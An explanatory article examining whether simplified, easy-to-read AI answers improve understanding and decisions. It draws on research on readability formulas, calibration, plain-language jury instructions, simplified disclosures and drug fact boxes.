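# Whether easy-to-read AI answers improve users' understanding and decisions

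## How understanding differs from readability and satisfaction

Language models are AI systems that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People now ask them questions they once took to a doctor, a lawyer or a search engine, and many users want short, simple answers. Developers have reason to provide these because preference training, which steers a model towards answers that people rate more highly, can reward readability as well as correctness.

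Whether easy-to-read answers help readers is partly an old question. Long before chatbots, courts, regulators and hospitals rewrote jury instructions, financial disclosures and consent forms in plain language. Plain language is writing whose wording, structure and design let its intended readers find, understand and use what they need. These reforms ran into a problem that has returned with AI. A text can score well on readability and please its readers, yet leave them knowing little more than the older version did. Researchers who measure only readability or only readers' approval will miss this problem.

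### What an easy-to-read answer changes

A readability-oriented answer is an AI answer written to be easy to read. It can use simpler words, less text, and a clearer structure, and it can let users ask follow-up questions. Drug leaflets contain sentences like "Patients on anticoagulant therapy should avoid non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs owing to the elevated risk of gastrointestinal hemorrhage."

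With simpler words, this becomes "If you take a blood thinner, avoid painkillers like ibuprofen, because they can make your stomach bleed." Most people will find that easier, but it is slightly less exact, since readers must guess which other drugs count as "painkillers like ibuprofen." Shortening it might leave only "Don't take ibuprofen with your blood thinner," which omits the reason and doesn't warn against naproxen, a similar drug. Adding structure, such as a two-column list of drugs to avoid and drugs to ask about, can keep all the content and make it quicker to find. Follow-up questions let readers ask about the tablets they have at home, which they can't do with a leaflet, but this helps only if they think to ask and the model answers correctly.

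Chatbots usually do several of these things at once, so a study that compares a chatbot's answer with a printed leaflet can find a real benefit without showing which of them caused it.

### Five outcomes that studies confuse

Researchers have used the word "understanding" for at least five different things. The table applies each to the blood-thinner leaflet.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example |
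|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or perceived understanding | Readers rate the text, or their own grasp of it | "How well do you understand this advice, from 1 to 7?" |
| Measured comprehension | Readers take a test on what the text says or implies | "Which of these four painkillers should you avoid?" |
| Decision quality | Researchers count how often people choose the option that experts, or the readers' own stated goals, mark as right | "You have a headache. Which of these boxes do you open?" |
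| Calibration | Researchers compare readers' confidence with how often they, or the AI, are right | "How sure are you of that choice, from 0 to 100%?" |
| Informed consent | Researchers check for a free choice by a capable person who has received and understood what matters to it | "What could go wrong with this treatment, and what could you do instead?" |

Satisfaction data is the easiest of these to collect. A large recent example is *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in late June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. In the survey, 34% of adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The most common reason was speed, cited by 28% of all adults, and 25% wanted to work out what was causing their symptoms. Many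 wanted to make sense of something a professional had already given them, including 22% who wanted to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% who wanted to understand lab results. Another 15% wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor at all.

Pew Research Center (2026) then asked the 1,306 respondents who used chatbots in these ways how helpful they found the information. Of these users, 47% called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. These ratings are opinions, and Pew did not check whether the information was correct, whether users had understood it, or what they did next. The users were also more inclined to favor AI than non-users were. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who felt more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who felt more concerned.

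Experiments often measure only readers' own perceptions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested AI-written explanations of the charts that specialists use to show why another AI system reached its prediction. The explanations raised readers' perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a 5-point scale and their perceived trust by 0.26 points. The analysis also indicated that the gain in perceived understanding led to the gain in trust. If so, an explanation that only feels clear could raise trust as much as one that improves actual understanding.

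A high rating for advice may largely reflect its style. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes a preregistered study in which people compared ChatGPT's replies to 50 newspaper advice-column dilemmas with the columnists' own. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and helpful, though they still preferred to take their own problems to a human. The paper also cites research that treats such advice as a "credence good", something whose quality the buyer cannot directly observe. People then judge it by what they can observe, such as fluent language and a confident tone.

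Comprehension tests avoid that problem but have others. Readers can often answer multiple-choice questions from general knowledge, without the text. What a test measures also depends on whether readers can look back at the text while they answer, because finding a fact on a page and remembering it a week later are different skills. Even so, tests can reveal gaps in understanding that don't show up in ratings. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports an international survey in which over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change. Given three possible definitions and three possible explanations, only about 41% could identify the ones that scientists most widely accept.

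How well people understand an answer does not fully determine how well they decide. A patient may choose well by following a one-line instruction without knowing the reason for it. Another may understand an answer perfectly and choose badly because the answer was wrong, which can happen with a language model. Informed consent requires more than a good choice. A patient who agrees under pressure or without understanding the risks has not given it, even if the option is medically the best one.

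### The Flesch–Kincaid formula and its limits

A readability score is a number computed from surface features of a text. The best known is probably the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Shortening the average sentence by ten words lowers the grade by 3.9, and cutting the average word from 1.6 syllables to 1.5 lowers it by about 1.2.

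The formula comes from the US Navy, which worried that its manuals were too hard for its sailors. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test. They also deleted every fifth word from 18 training manual passages and had each sailor try to fill in the missing words in nine of the passages. A passage counted as grade 9, for instance, if half the sailors who read at grade 9 could restore at least 35% of its missing words. The researchers then used regression to find the equation that best predicted those grades from sentence length and word length.

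Although the formula was based on a test of real readers, people who use it today don't test anyone, and the calculation ignores meaning. "Stop the pills if you get a rash" has eight words of one syllable each, so its grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = −0.67, which is below the first year of school. "Start the pills if you get a rash" gets the same grade, but a patient who follows it could come to serious harm.

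Kincaid and colleagues regarded readability formulas as accurate only to within one grade, but their own data contain much larger errors. The new Flesch formula overestimated the difficulty of a passage on when to salute, giving grade 9.3 when the sailors' results gave 5.8. It underestimated a passage on rope construction, giving 11.8 when the sailors' results gave 16.1. The researchers also said that a writer can easily lower a score by cutting sentences in two.

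In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) directly tested whether lowering a text's grade-level score improves comprehension, again with Navy recruits. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test in three ways: with more common words, with simpler sentences, and with both. Making both changes lowered the average Flesch–Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 5.5. Each recruit read either the originals or one set of rewrites.

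In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before reading, like someone looking up a fact in a manual. Using more common words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, but simpler sentences did not help. A second experiment, with 571 recruits under time pressure, gave a similar result, with more common words raising the weakest readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%. A third used the fill-in-the-blank test on which the readability formula is based. The text with both changes scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than the original, a difference that could easily be chance.

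Only the fourth experiment showed a gain large enough to matter in practice. Its 244 recruits had to read each passage, put it away and then answer questions they had not seen beforehand. Weaker readers did 13% better with more common words, while stronger readers gained almost nothing. Of the three rewrites, the vocabulary change helped the most, even though it lowered the readability grade the least, to 10.1.

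Duffy and U'Ren did find that readers made more mistakes on passages that scored as harder. In the first experiment, the correlation between the original passages' readability grade and the number of correct answers was −0.70. They suggested that writers who choose short words and sentences also tend to organize their material well and give examples, and that those habits may explain much of the better comprehension. If so, mechanically shortening the sentences of a badly organized text improves its score without fixing the organization.

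The readers in these experiments were young men in military training, and the rewriting followed strict word lists and sentence rules. A language model can also reorganize a text or add an example, so the weak results from 1982 do not establish what an AI rewrite can do. They are still a reason not to treat a lower reading grade as proof of better understanding. Readability scores have also failed to predict how well people understand AI-written summaries, yet some researchers still treat them as proof. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), for example, used five readability formulas to assess how understandable AI explanations of medical diagnoses were.

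Readability formulas remain useful for describing style. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) used them to compare physicians' answers with those of several language models that had not been told to write simply. On one set of medical questions, the physicians' answers averaged grade 11.5. Some of the models came close to that level, but the versions of GPT-5 and Claude in the study wrote markedly more complex prose, which shows that AI answers are not easy to read by default.

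### Calibration, with a worked example

Suppose a reader studies a hard text, gets five of ten questions about it right, and rates their confidence in each answer, averaging 60%. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, here 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points. The same reader then studies an easy text on a comparable topic, gets six of ten questions right, and averages 80% confidence.

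| | Hard text | Easy text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 20 points |

Accuracy has risen by 10 points and overconfidence has doubled. The easy text improves comprehension, but a study that reported only comprehension would not show the added overconfidence. Whether readers are better off depends on what their confidence leads them to do. Someone who is 60% sure about a drug interaction may well ring a pharmacist, but may not bother when 80% sure. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a food allergy, where it is better to skip a meal one is unsure about than to eat it and end up in hospital.

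Average confidence also doesn't show which answers a reader doubts. Two readers of the easy text could each get six of ten questions right with an average confidence of 80%. The first might report 80% on every question, while the second reports 95% on the six correct answers and 57.5% on the four wrong ones. Both would be overconfident by 20 points, but the second would have some idea which answers to check. Researchers call that ability discrimination, and it needs its own measure. They can study both calibration and discrimination for a reader's own answers or for the reader's judgments of whether an AI's answers are right. With only ten questions, one lucky guess shifts accuracy by 10 points, so studies average over many readers and items.

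### Why easy text can feel like understanding

One possible explanation from psychology for why people's confidence might exceed their knowledge is processing fluency, which Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, define as a subjective feeling of ease or difficulty that comes with mental work. They note that it influences people's estimates of how well they will remember what they have studied. According to *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of research on health leaflets and advertising, people's judgments depend on this feeling as well as on the content, and familiar, simple words help to make reading feel easy. Fluency also affects belief, according to experiments cited in *Make It Short and Easy*, an article on usernames and trust, in which people believed trivia statements more when they could process them easily.

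Readable answers are meant to be easy to process, and that ease can either harm or help judgment. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* summarizes evidence on both sides. In one experiment, researchers asked people how many animals Moses took on the ark, and more of them noticed that it should have been Noah when the question appeared in a hard-to-read font. In another, people who saw a health infographic became better at spotting false health news than people who read an ordinary news story, possibly because the infographic freed attention for thinking. Fonts and pictures differ from wording, so neither result directly predicts what happens when a chatbot replaces long words with short ones.

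A second line of research concerns the "illusion of explanatory depth", the name the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave in 2002 to people's tendency to believe they understand a mechanism in more detail than they do. As Gaviria and Corredor describe Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked. They then answered a question that required real knowledge of each mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking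 pasta.

One proposed reason is that people confuse two kinds of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* distinguishes knowing how to use a device from knowing how its parts make it work. The question "How does this work?" can refer to either. A short AI answer often provides the first kind. Someone who has read "Don't take ibuprofen with your blood thinner" knows what to do in one situation, but may feel ready for others that the sentence doesn't cover.

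*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reviews research suggesting that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone has just explained a subject to them. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) list a related common illusion, in which listeners believe that the explainer understands the matter well and that the explanation is correct and complete. This belief is risky with a language model, which can write an invented explanation as smoothly as a sound one.

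Asking readers to explain a topic before they rate their understanding of it is no substitute for testing what they know. In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for the others. The exercise seems to make people humbler about their understanding in general.

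### What a trial compares

The first experiment by Meyers and colleagues had no control group that rated the devices twice without explaining anything. People often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, whatever happens in between, so it was unclear how much of the drop came from explaining. The next two experiments added a control group that copied out a text instead, and explaining still lowered ratings.

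In any study of AI answers, what a result means depends on the comparator, which is whatever researchers test the simplified text against. Suppose readers score 50% on a comprehension test after reading a hospital's original leaflet, 65% after reading a skilled human editor's rewrite and 64% after reading an AI rewrite. A trial comparing the AI rewrite with the original would report a gain of 14 percentage points, while one comparing it with the editor's version would report no gain. The first result would mostly show that the original leaflet was bad, so the second would be more useful to a hospital that already employs an editor. For someone at home with a worrying symptom, the realistic comparator may be a web search or no information at all.

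In a randomized trial, chance decides which participants receive which text, so the keenest readers, for example, can't choose the AI version and make it look better than it is. With enough participants, the groups should be alike in everything except the text, so the text is the only likely cause of a clear difference in results. Small groups can still differ by chance. In Duffy and U'Ren's third experiment, which had only 31 recruits in each condition, the groups' reading ability differed by up to seven percentage points before anyone saw a test passage, and the researchers had to adjust the results statistically.

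Most trials test whether one text is better than another. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new text is no more than slightly worse, which makes sense when it has some other advantage, such as being shorter or cheaper. Researchers must decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, say 5 percentage points of comprehension. Suppose readers of a short AI version score 1 point below readers of the full document. If the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the short version passes. If the interval runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better, it fails, even though the average difference is the same and is not statistically significant. A small study that finds "no significant difference" may have had too few readers to detect a serious loss.

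Choosing the limit is a judgment about harm as much as about statistics. For example, on a question about when to stop taking a drug, a limit of 5 percentage points means accepting that up to 50 more patients in every 1,000 might get the answer wrong.

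## Jury instructions and court forms rewritten in plain English

Courts gave researchers an early chance to test plain language on people who had to use it. Near the end of a trial, the judge tells jurors what the law requires, usually by reading instructions aloud, and they must apply the law to the evidence whatever their schooling or first language. Researchers can also check jurors' understanding against the law. For example, they can count how many jurors wrongly believe that defendants in criminal trials generally have to prove their innocence.

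Many judges use pattern instructions, which are standard texts that committees of judges or lawyers write. According to *Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (Severance and Loftus, 1982), judges hesitate to depart from wording that higher courts have approved, because an appeals court can reverse a verdict over a small error in how the judge stated the law.

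*Jury Instructions* (Steele and Thornburg, 1988) showed from past cases that courts have been much less willing to act when jurors misunderstand a correct statement of the law. In one Texas trial, the jury had to decide whether a driver could have avoided a collision by taking ordinary care. One juror told the others that answering yes would make the driver a criminal, so another juror changed his vote. The Texas Supreme Court agreed that the first juror had misread the question but refused to order a new trial.

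Jurors who ask what an instruction means may not get an explanation. Severance and Loftus collected the written questions that juries sent to 19 judges in King County, Washington, over one year. Of 405 juries, 99 sent at least one question. Several asked what "intent" or "reasonable doubt" meant, and the judges mostly told them to reread the instructions.

### The wording that makes instructions hard

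In a study published in 1979, Robert and Veda Charrow examined which features of legal language confuse jurors. According to Steele and Thornburg, the Charrows played recordings of 14 pattern instructions to 35 people on jury duty in Maryland. The jurors then explained each instruction in their own words. This paraphrase test is based on the assumption that people can't accurately restate something they haven't understood.

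The jurors' answers suggested that they had trouble with particular constructions, including passive verbs, multiple negatives, misplaced phrases and verbs turned into nouns. The table shows some of the problems that the Charrows and later researchers identified.

| Feature | Harder wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Passive verb | "All the evidence must be considered" | "You must consider all the evidence" |
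| Verb turned into a noun | "Failure of recollection" | "People forget" |
| Two negatives | "Not uncommon" | "Common" |
| Interrupting clause | "The jurors, after weighing the evidence, must agree" | "After weighing the evidence, the jurors must agree" |
| Undefined legal term | "A preponderance of the evidence" | "The greater weight of the evidence" |

The Charrows rewrote the instructions to remove these features. According to Severance and Loftus, the Charrows also replaced rare words with common ones, shortened lists to two items where possible, and ordered the material more logically. In one new introduction, they told jurors to expect three points and then numbered them.

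Two California jury instructions show several of these changes. The state's 1969 instruction on witnesses' memories began: "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." The 2003 version reads: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." Randall (2019) points out in *How Just Is Justice?* that four of the ten words in the original are negative in form or meaning. The original's nouns also leave out who is forgetting and what they forget, so listeners have to infer both.

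The Flesch–Kincaid grade falls from about 13.5 to 6.9. The entire drop comes from shorter words, since the new sentence is twice as long as either of the old ones. The formula does not measure the double negative or the lack of any mention of people in the old wording, which linguists would most expect to confuse a listener.

### How much rewriting raised test scores

The Charrows tested their new versions on 48 other jurors. Comprehension improved by 35% overall and by 93% for an instruction on agency, the law on when one person acts for another. Steele and Thornburg noted that comprehension improved even for conceptually difficult instructions. They took this as evidence against lawyers' argument that jurors struggle with the law's ideas and that rewording won't help.

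Steele and Thornburg then ran their own test with 60 people waiting for jury duty in Dallas. They rewrote five Texas pattern instructions themselves, to show that lawyers without training in linguistics could do it. Each person heard one version of each instruction once and then paraphrased it. The researchers listed the legally important points in every instruction and scored each point in the paraphrase as right, wrong or missing.

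Jurors correctly restated about 13% of the points in the pattern instructions and about 24% in the rewrites. The researchers summarized this by saying that jurors understood less than half of the standard instructions and about twice as much after rewriting, which makes comprehension sound much higher than it was. The biggest improvement was on "new and independent cause", a rule about later events that break the link between someone's carelessness and an injury. Scores there rose from 5.8% to 29.7%, a gain of 408%, but jurors still failed to restate 70% of the points. On the presumption of innocence, the score rose only from 17.4% to 23.3%.

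When they paraphrased the pattern instructions, jurors left out 86% of the points and misstated only 1.5%. Steele and Thornburg counted the omissions as failures to understand, but someone who hears a long instruction once may understand it and then forget half of it. Critics have made this objection to paraphrase tests in general. Whether jurors misunderstood a rule or forgot it may matter little in a real trial if they have no written copy, because they can't apply a rule they don't remember.

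Other methods of testing comprehension give higher scores. The psychologist Amiram Elwork and colleagues showed 314 volunteers in Nebraska a video of a judge reading jury instructions, then asked them short questions. Steele and Thornburg report that people who heard the pattern instructions in an attempted murder case got 51% right, and that the score rose to 66% with a first rewrite and 80% with a second.

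Randall's experiments separated the effect of the wording from the effect of having a copy to read. The Massachusetts bar association wanted to rewrite the state's civil jury instructions and needed evidence to persuade skeptical judges. The team tested six instructions in their current form and in plain English. Some participants only listened to a recording, while others read the text as they listened. Everyone answered true/false questions after each instruction.

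The first experiment, with 214 undergraduates, found small differences. Plain English raised the average score from 84.9% to 87.4%, and reading along with the instructions raised it from 84.5% to 89.0%. Students are used to concentrating on lectures, and they did well even on the old instructions, so they had little room to improve. By contrast, nearly half of the Massachusetts jury pool had no education beyond high school.

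Randall therefore repeated the experiment with 389 people from across the state, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their education was closer to that of real jurors, and their scores varied much more.

| | Current wording | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only | 67% (125 people) | 79% (99 people) |
| Reading while listening | 80% (66 people) | 85% (99 people) |

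Giving people a copy of the original instructions helped about as much as rewriting them in plain English. When people had a copy, plain English added only five points, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A court that can't agree on new wording could still give jurors printed copies of its existing instructions. In a 2007 survey that Randall cites, most states gave the whole jury a single copy, and five states did not always provide one.

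These scores look far better than the ones from Dallas partly because people can get many true/false questions right by guessing. If people answer correctly when they know the answer and guess at random when they don't, a score of 67% means they knew 34% of the answers, and 79% means they knew 58%. Real guessing is surely less tidy, but this rough correction raises the gain from plain English among listeners from 12 points to 24.

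Randall blamed passive verbs and legal terms for much of the difficulty. In the student experiment, the two instructions with the most passive verbs and legal terms had the lowest scores and improved most after rewriting. One of them, on the standard of proof in civil cases, had 11 passive verbs and used "preponderance of the evidence" three times before defining it. In an older study of former jurors, more than half thought that phrase meant either thinking the evidence over slowly or inspecting the exhibits during deliberations.

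The evidence for these two causes is weaker than the evidence that rewriting works. It rests on a correlation of −0.7 across only six instructions, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. The rewrites also removed negatives, nouns made from verbs, and nested clauses, so any of these changes could have helped. *Tackling Legalese* (2014), an earlier report on Randall's research, linked errors to passives and to presupposed information, which a sentence treats as already known.

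### Court forms

People who fill in court forms often have no lawyer to explain them, so a confusing form can make someone lose their case. In *Is Plain Language Better?*, Mindlin tested two California forms on 60 people called for jury service in Sacramento in 2005. One was a proof of service, which records that someone has delivered legal papers to the other side. The other was a "subpoena duces tecum", which the plain version renamed "Order to Go to Court and Provide Documents".

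Each person saw the old version of one form and the new version of the other. An administrator read ten questions about each form aloud and gave people 20 seconds to write each answer. Of the 30 people who saw the old proof of service, 7 (23%) correctly said what it was for, compared with 21 of the 30 (70%) who saw the new one. For the subpoena, 60% of those who saw the old version could say what it required them to do, compared with 90% of those who saw the new one.

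Those were the most striking of the ten questions. Across all ten, average scores rose from 61% to 81% for the proof of service and from 66% to 77% for the subpoena. People also rated the new forms as easier to read, so here ratings and test scores improved together.

Mindlin worked for Transcend, the company whose readability index had guided the redesign, so she had a commercial interest in a good result. The new forms also differed in layout, graphics and titles as well as wording, and a title that describes a form's purpose makes it much easier to say what the form is for. A court choosing between two complete forms needn't know which of these changes improved understanding. Mindlin did not measure whether people then delivered the papers correctly or turned up with the right documents, which would matter to a court. She predicted better compliance and recommended that future studies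 check it.

### Shorter instructions and harsher verdicts

Rewriting jury instructions for clarity often shortens them, and shorter instructions may affect verdicts for reasons unrelated to understanding. The evidence comes from a 2017 analysis by Chantelle Baguley, Blake McKimmie and Barbara Masser, which Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarizes. They collected 121 jury instructions from 75 published studies with 12,184 participants, 72% of them university students. For each instruction, they recorded its complexity, the amount of information it contained, and the verdicts mock jurors favored.

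The researchers also recorded whether each instruction favored conviction or acquittal. For example, they counted a definition of murder as favoring conviction, and a warning to be careful with the prosecution's eyewitness as favoring acquittal. If jurors were using the instructions, their verdicts should have leaned the same way. Verdicts did so when the legal concepts were simpler and when there was less background material around the key principles. Using simpler language or providing the instructions in writing made no such difference.

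Shorter instructions were associated with more punitive verdicts, whichever side the instructions favored. Baguley and colleagues suggest that jurors who have less to consider may feel less doubt and more confidence. In a criminal trial, extra confidence mostly helps the prosecution, because a juror who thinks the defendant is probably guilty must acquit if they have reasonable doubts but will convict if they don't.

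This was an association across existing studies, not a randomized trial, so the studies with short instructions may also have used different kinds of cases or stronger evidence against the defendant. Even so, the finding is a reason to treat plain wording and short length as separate choices, both when lawyers rewrite instructions and when language models summarize court opinions.

A small survey of real jurors fits the explanation about confidence. In *Objective and subjective comprehension of jury instructions in criminal trials*, McKimmie, Antrobus and Baguley surveyed 33 people who had just served on juries in Brisbane, Australia. The jurors rated their understanding of "beyond reasonable doubt" at an average of 6.6 on a 7-point scale, but only 13 of the 33 explained it accurately. Jurors who felt they understood the phrase better were no more likely to explain it accurately.

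Jurors who felt they understood the phrase better also thought more highly of the prosecution's case (a correlation of 0.42), but how well they actually understood it was not linked to their view of the case. It is unclear which caused which, because jurors who found the prosecution convincing may have felt that everything was clear, including the instructions. Only 22% of the jurors who received the survey returned it. McKimmie and colleagues called their conclusions tentative, and they did not test whether simpler instructions make jurors feel more certain.

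### Whether jurors applied the law better

Most of the studies that found gains in comprehension did not test verdicts. Neither the Charrows nor Steele and Thornburg gave jurors a case to decide. Randall asked people what the instructions meant, including which side should win in certain circumstances, but gave them no evidence to weigh. These studies therefore don't show whether jurors with higher scores would make better decisions.

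Several experiments found that rewording jury instructions improves comprehension, sometimes by a lot. Baguley and colleagues argued that if simpler language didn't bring verdicts into line with the instructions, it probably hadn't improved comprehension much, because jurors can only apply what they understand. But jurors can also understand a rule and fail to follow it, so plain wording may raise comprehension scores more reliably than it changes verdicts.

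Severance and Loftus showed 216 students an hour-long video of a burglary trial. Some students then heard no instructions, some heard a general introduction to a juror's duties, and some heard that introduction plus pattern instructions on intent, reasonable doubt and previous convictions. Afterward, the students answered multiple-choice questions about the law and judged ten short cases. In one case, a car dealer accused a man of taking a car, and students were asked whether they agreed that the man had to prove he wasn't there. Students who understood the burden of proof should have disagreed.

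Comprehension and judgment did not always improve together. The instruction on reasonable doubt cut comprehension errors to 26%, from 34% among students who had heard only the introduction, but it did not reliably improve their judgments of the cases. The instruction on previous convictions allowed jurors to use a defendant's record only to decide whether to believe the defendant's testimony. Students who heard it had the same comprehension error rate as those with no instructions, 52%, but they judged 56% of the relevant cases correctly, compared with 45%. The test had few questions on this topic, so it could have missed a small gain in comprehension.

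Severance and Loftus rewrote ordinary pattern jury instructions and found that the new versions improved understanding. Two legal experts checked that the new versions still stated the law correctly. In *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, Severance, Greene and Loftus (1984) concluded that rewording can help jurors apply the law as well as understand it.

In a 1977 study by Elwork's group, jurors understood negligence instructions better when they were rewritten. Later researchers disagree about whether the rewritten version also helped jurors apply the law. Steele and Thornburg report that jurors made fewer errors, while Severance and Loftus say there was no evidence of that.

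In a later study, Elwork's group showed the same videotaped trials to juries given either pattern or rewritten instructions, and the verdicts differed significantly. Since the evidence was identical, the instructions probably caused the difference, but this does not show that the rewritten instructions led to more correct verdicts. When reasonable people can disagree about the evidence, there is no known correct verdict to compare against, and a researcher can only check whether jurors' verdicts follow from what they believed about the facts and the law.

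Elwork's group compared verdicts in a negligence case with the jurors' own understanding of the law, and found some that contradicted it. As one remedy, Baguley and colleagues suggest a special verdict form on which jurors write down their decision on each issue in the trial. A judge could then see whether the verdict matches those answers.

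## Simplified disclosures, drug fact boxes and decision aids

Researchers can judge whether some consumer choices are right more easily than they can judge jury verdicts. For example, an investor who will sell within a month should avoid funds that charge several percent to join, and a patient offered two drugs with similar side effects should usually take the one that works better. Experiments on choices like these can test whether an easier text changes people's decisions as well as their knowledge.

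### A shorter prospectus for investors

A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it for them. Each US fund publishes a prospectus describing its aims, risks and charges, sometimes over hundreds of pages. In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, proposed letting funds send investors a "Summary Prospectus" of two to four pages instead. It expected this to help investors make better-informed decisions.

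Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the proposal on 186 Harvard office staff, almost all of them college graduates. Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four real stock funds and another $100,000 among four real bond funds. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the full prospectuses, only the summaries, or the summaries with the option to request the full versions, though very few did. They also randomly assigned people to invest for a month or a year. They then paid each person 0.1% of the final value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100.

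The summaries made no detectable difference to the fees or past returns of the funds people chose, or to their confidence in their choices. But people with summaries took less time to choose both portfolios, an average of 22.5 minutes compared with 31.2 minutes for people with full prospectuses.

Both groups made the same expensive mistake with loads, which are charges for buying or selling a fund. A 2% load matters little to someone who will hold the fund for 20 years, but to make up for it in one month, the fund would have to beat a similar no-load fund at an annualized rate of 27%. People investing for one month should have picked the lowest loads on offer, which averaged about 1%, but they chose funds with loads averaging 3%. The summaries listed the fees near the top but did not reduce this error. When asked afterward what had mattered to them, people ranked fees sixth out of 11 factors,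 well behind past performance.

The experiment gave people little reason to care about fees. An extra 2% in fees on $100,000 is $2,000, but participants received only a thousandth of the portfolio's value, so the extra fees cost them about $2. The results also don't rule out modest effects. Among people choosing stock funds for a year, those with summaries paid 0.31 percentage points more in total fees, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 points less to 0.8 points more.

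According to Beshears and colleagues, an earlier study by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano did find that people who saw summary information responded more strongly to a fund's past performance. Those summaries were much briefer and emphasized how each fund compared with similar ones. But the funds were fictional, and people only rated their intentions on 7-point scales. A comparison can also draw attention to the wrong thing, and a short-term investor would have gained more from a comparison of loads.

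### Simpler privacy notices

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested privacy notices by having a market research firm survey people about risky sexual behavior. The survey was a sham, presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Before the questions, each person saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. One version followed all the usual advice, including clear titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable font. Others followed some of it, and one followed none. A control group saw a blank screen.

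Chilton said the version of the policy that followed all the advice explicitly told people that the researchers would sell their data, give it to insurance companies and not keep it secure. Those terms should have alarmed anyone who understood them. Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that simplification had little or no effect on how much sensitive information people were willing to reveal, how well they understood the notice, or what they thought their rights were. People said they were satisfied with the policy, and so did the control group, who had not seen one.

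Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that privacy disclosures are useless. He and his coauthor circulated a draft of their paper to colleagues before collecting any data, to guard against suspicion that his view had shaped the results.

One likely reason for the result is that people skip such notices. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a review for the UK government, cites a study that tracked US households' browsing and found that people opened the license agreement 63 times in 131,729 visits to software sellers' websites. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* recounts how the software company PC Pitstop hid a $1,000 prize offer in its license agreement, which nobody claimed for four months.

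Yet getting people to read may not be enough. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler had 1,441 Americans read extracts from Facebook's and Google's privacy policies, in either older, vague wording or newer wording that described the companies' practices explicitly. According to the University of Chicago Law School, participants showed evidence of close reading, but the wording made no measurable difference to their views. Many believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even after reading the vague version. Strahilevitz's explanation was that lawyers look at the words, while other people draw on their experience of what companies do.

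Some people may also prefer not to know what a disclosure says, and a clearer notice can't help them if they don't open it. Svirsky (2025) offered people a 50-cent bonus that might mean giving up the privacy of their Facebook profile, and they could click to find out whether it would. In the study, 56% didn't click, and only 40% kept their profile private. Svirsky contrasts this with people's willingness to give up nearly an hour's wages to protect the same information.

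### A table that changed which drug people chose

Drug advertisements in the United States must come with information about risks, but they often don't give figures for how well the drug works. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, researchers at Dartmouth Medical School, designed a "drug facts box" to provide these figures. It is a one-page table that shows what happened to people who took the drug and people who didn't.

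The invented example below puts two heartburn drugs in one table.

| Out of 100 people, after two weeks | Sugar pill | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn has gone | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Has had headaches | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The sugar-pill column shows what would have happened without either drug. Subtracting its figures from those in the other columns shows that Drug A clears heartburn for 15 more people in every 100, and Drug B for 40 more. Each drug also gives headaches to two more people in every 100, so most people with bad heartburn should prefer Drug B.

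An advertiser could truthfully call both drugs "proven to relieve heartburn." The advertiser could also say that Drug A makes relief 75% more likely, since 35 is 75% more than 20. These claims are easy to read but wouldn't help anyone choose between the drugs.

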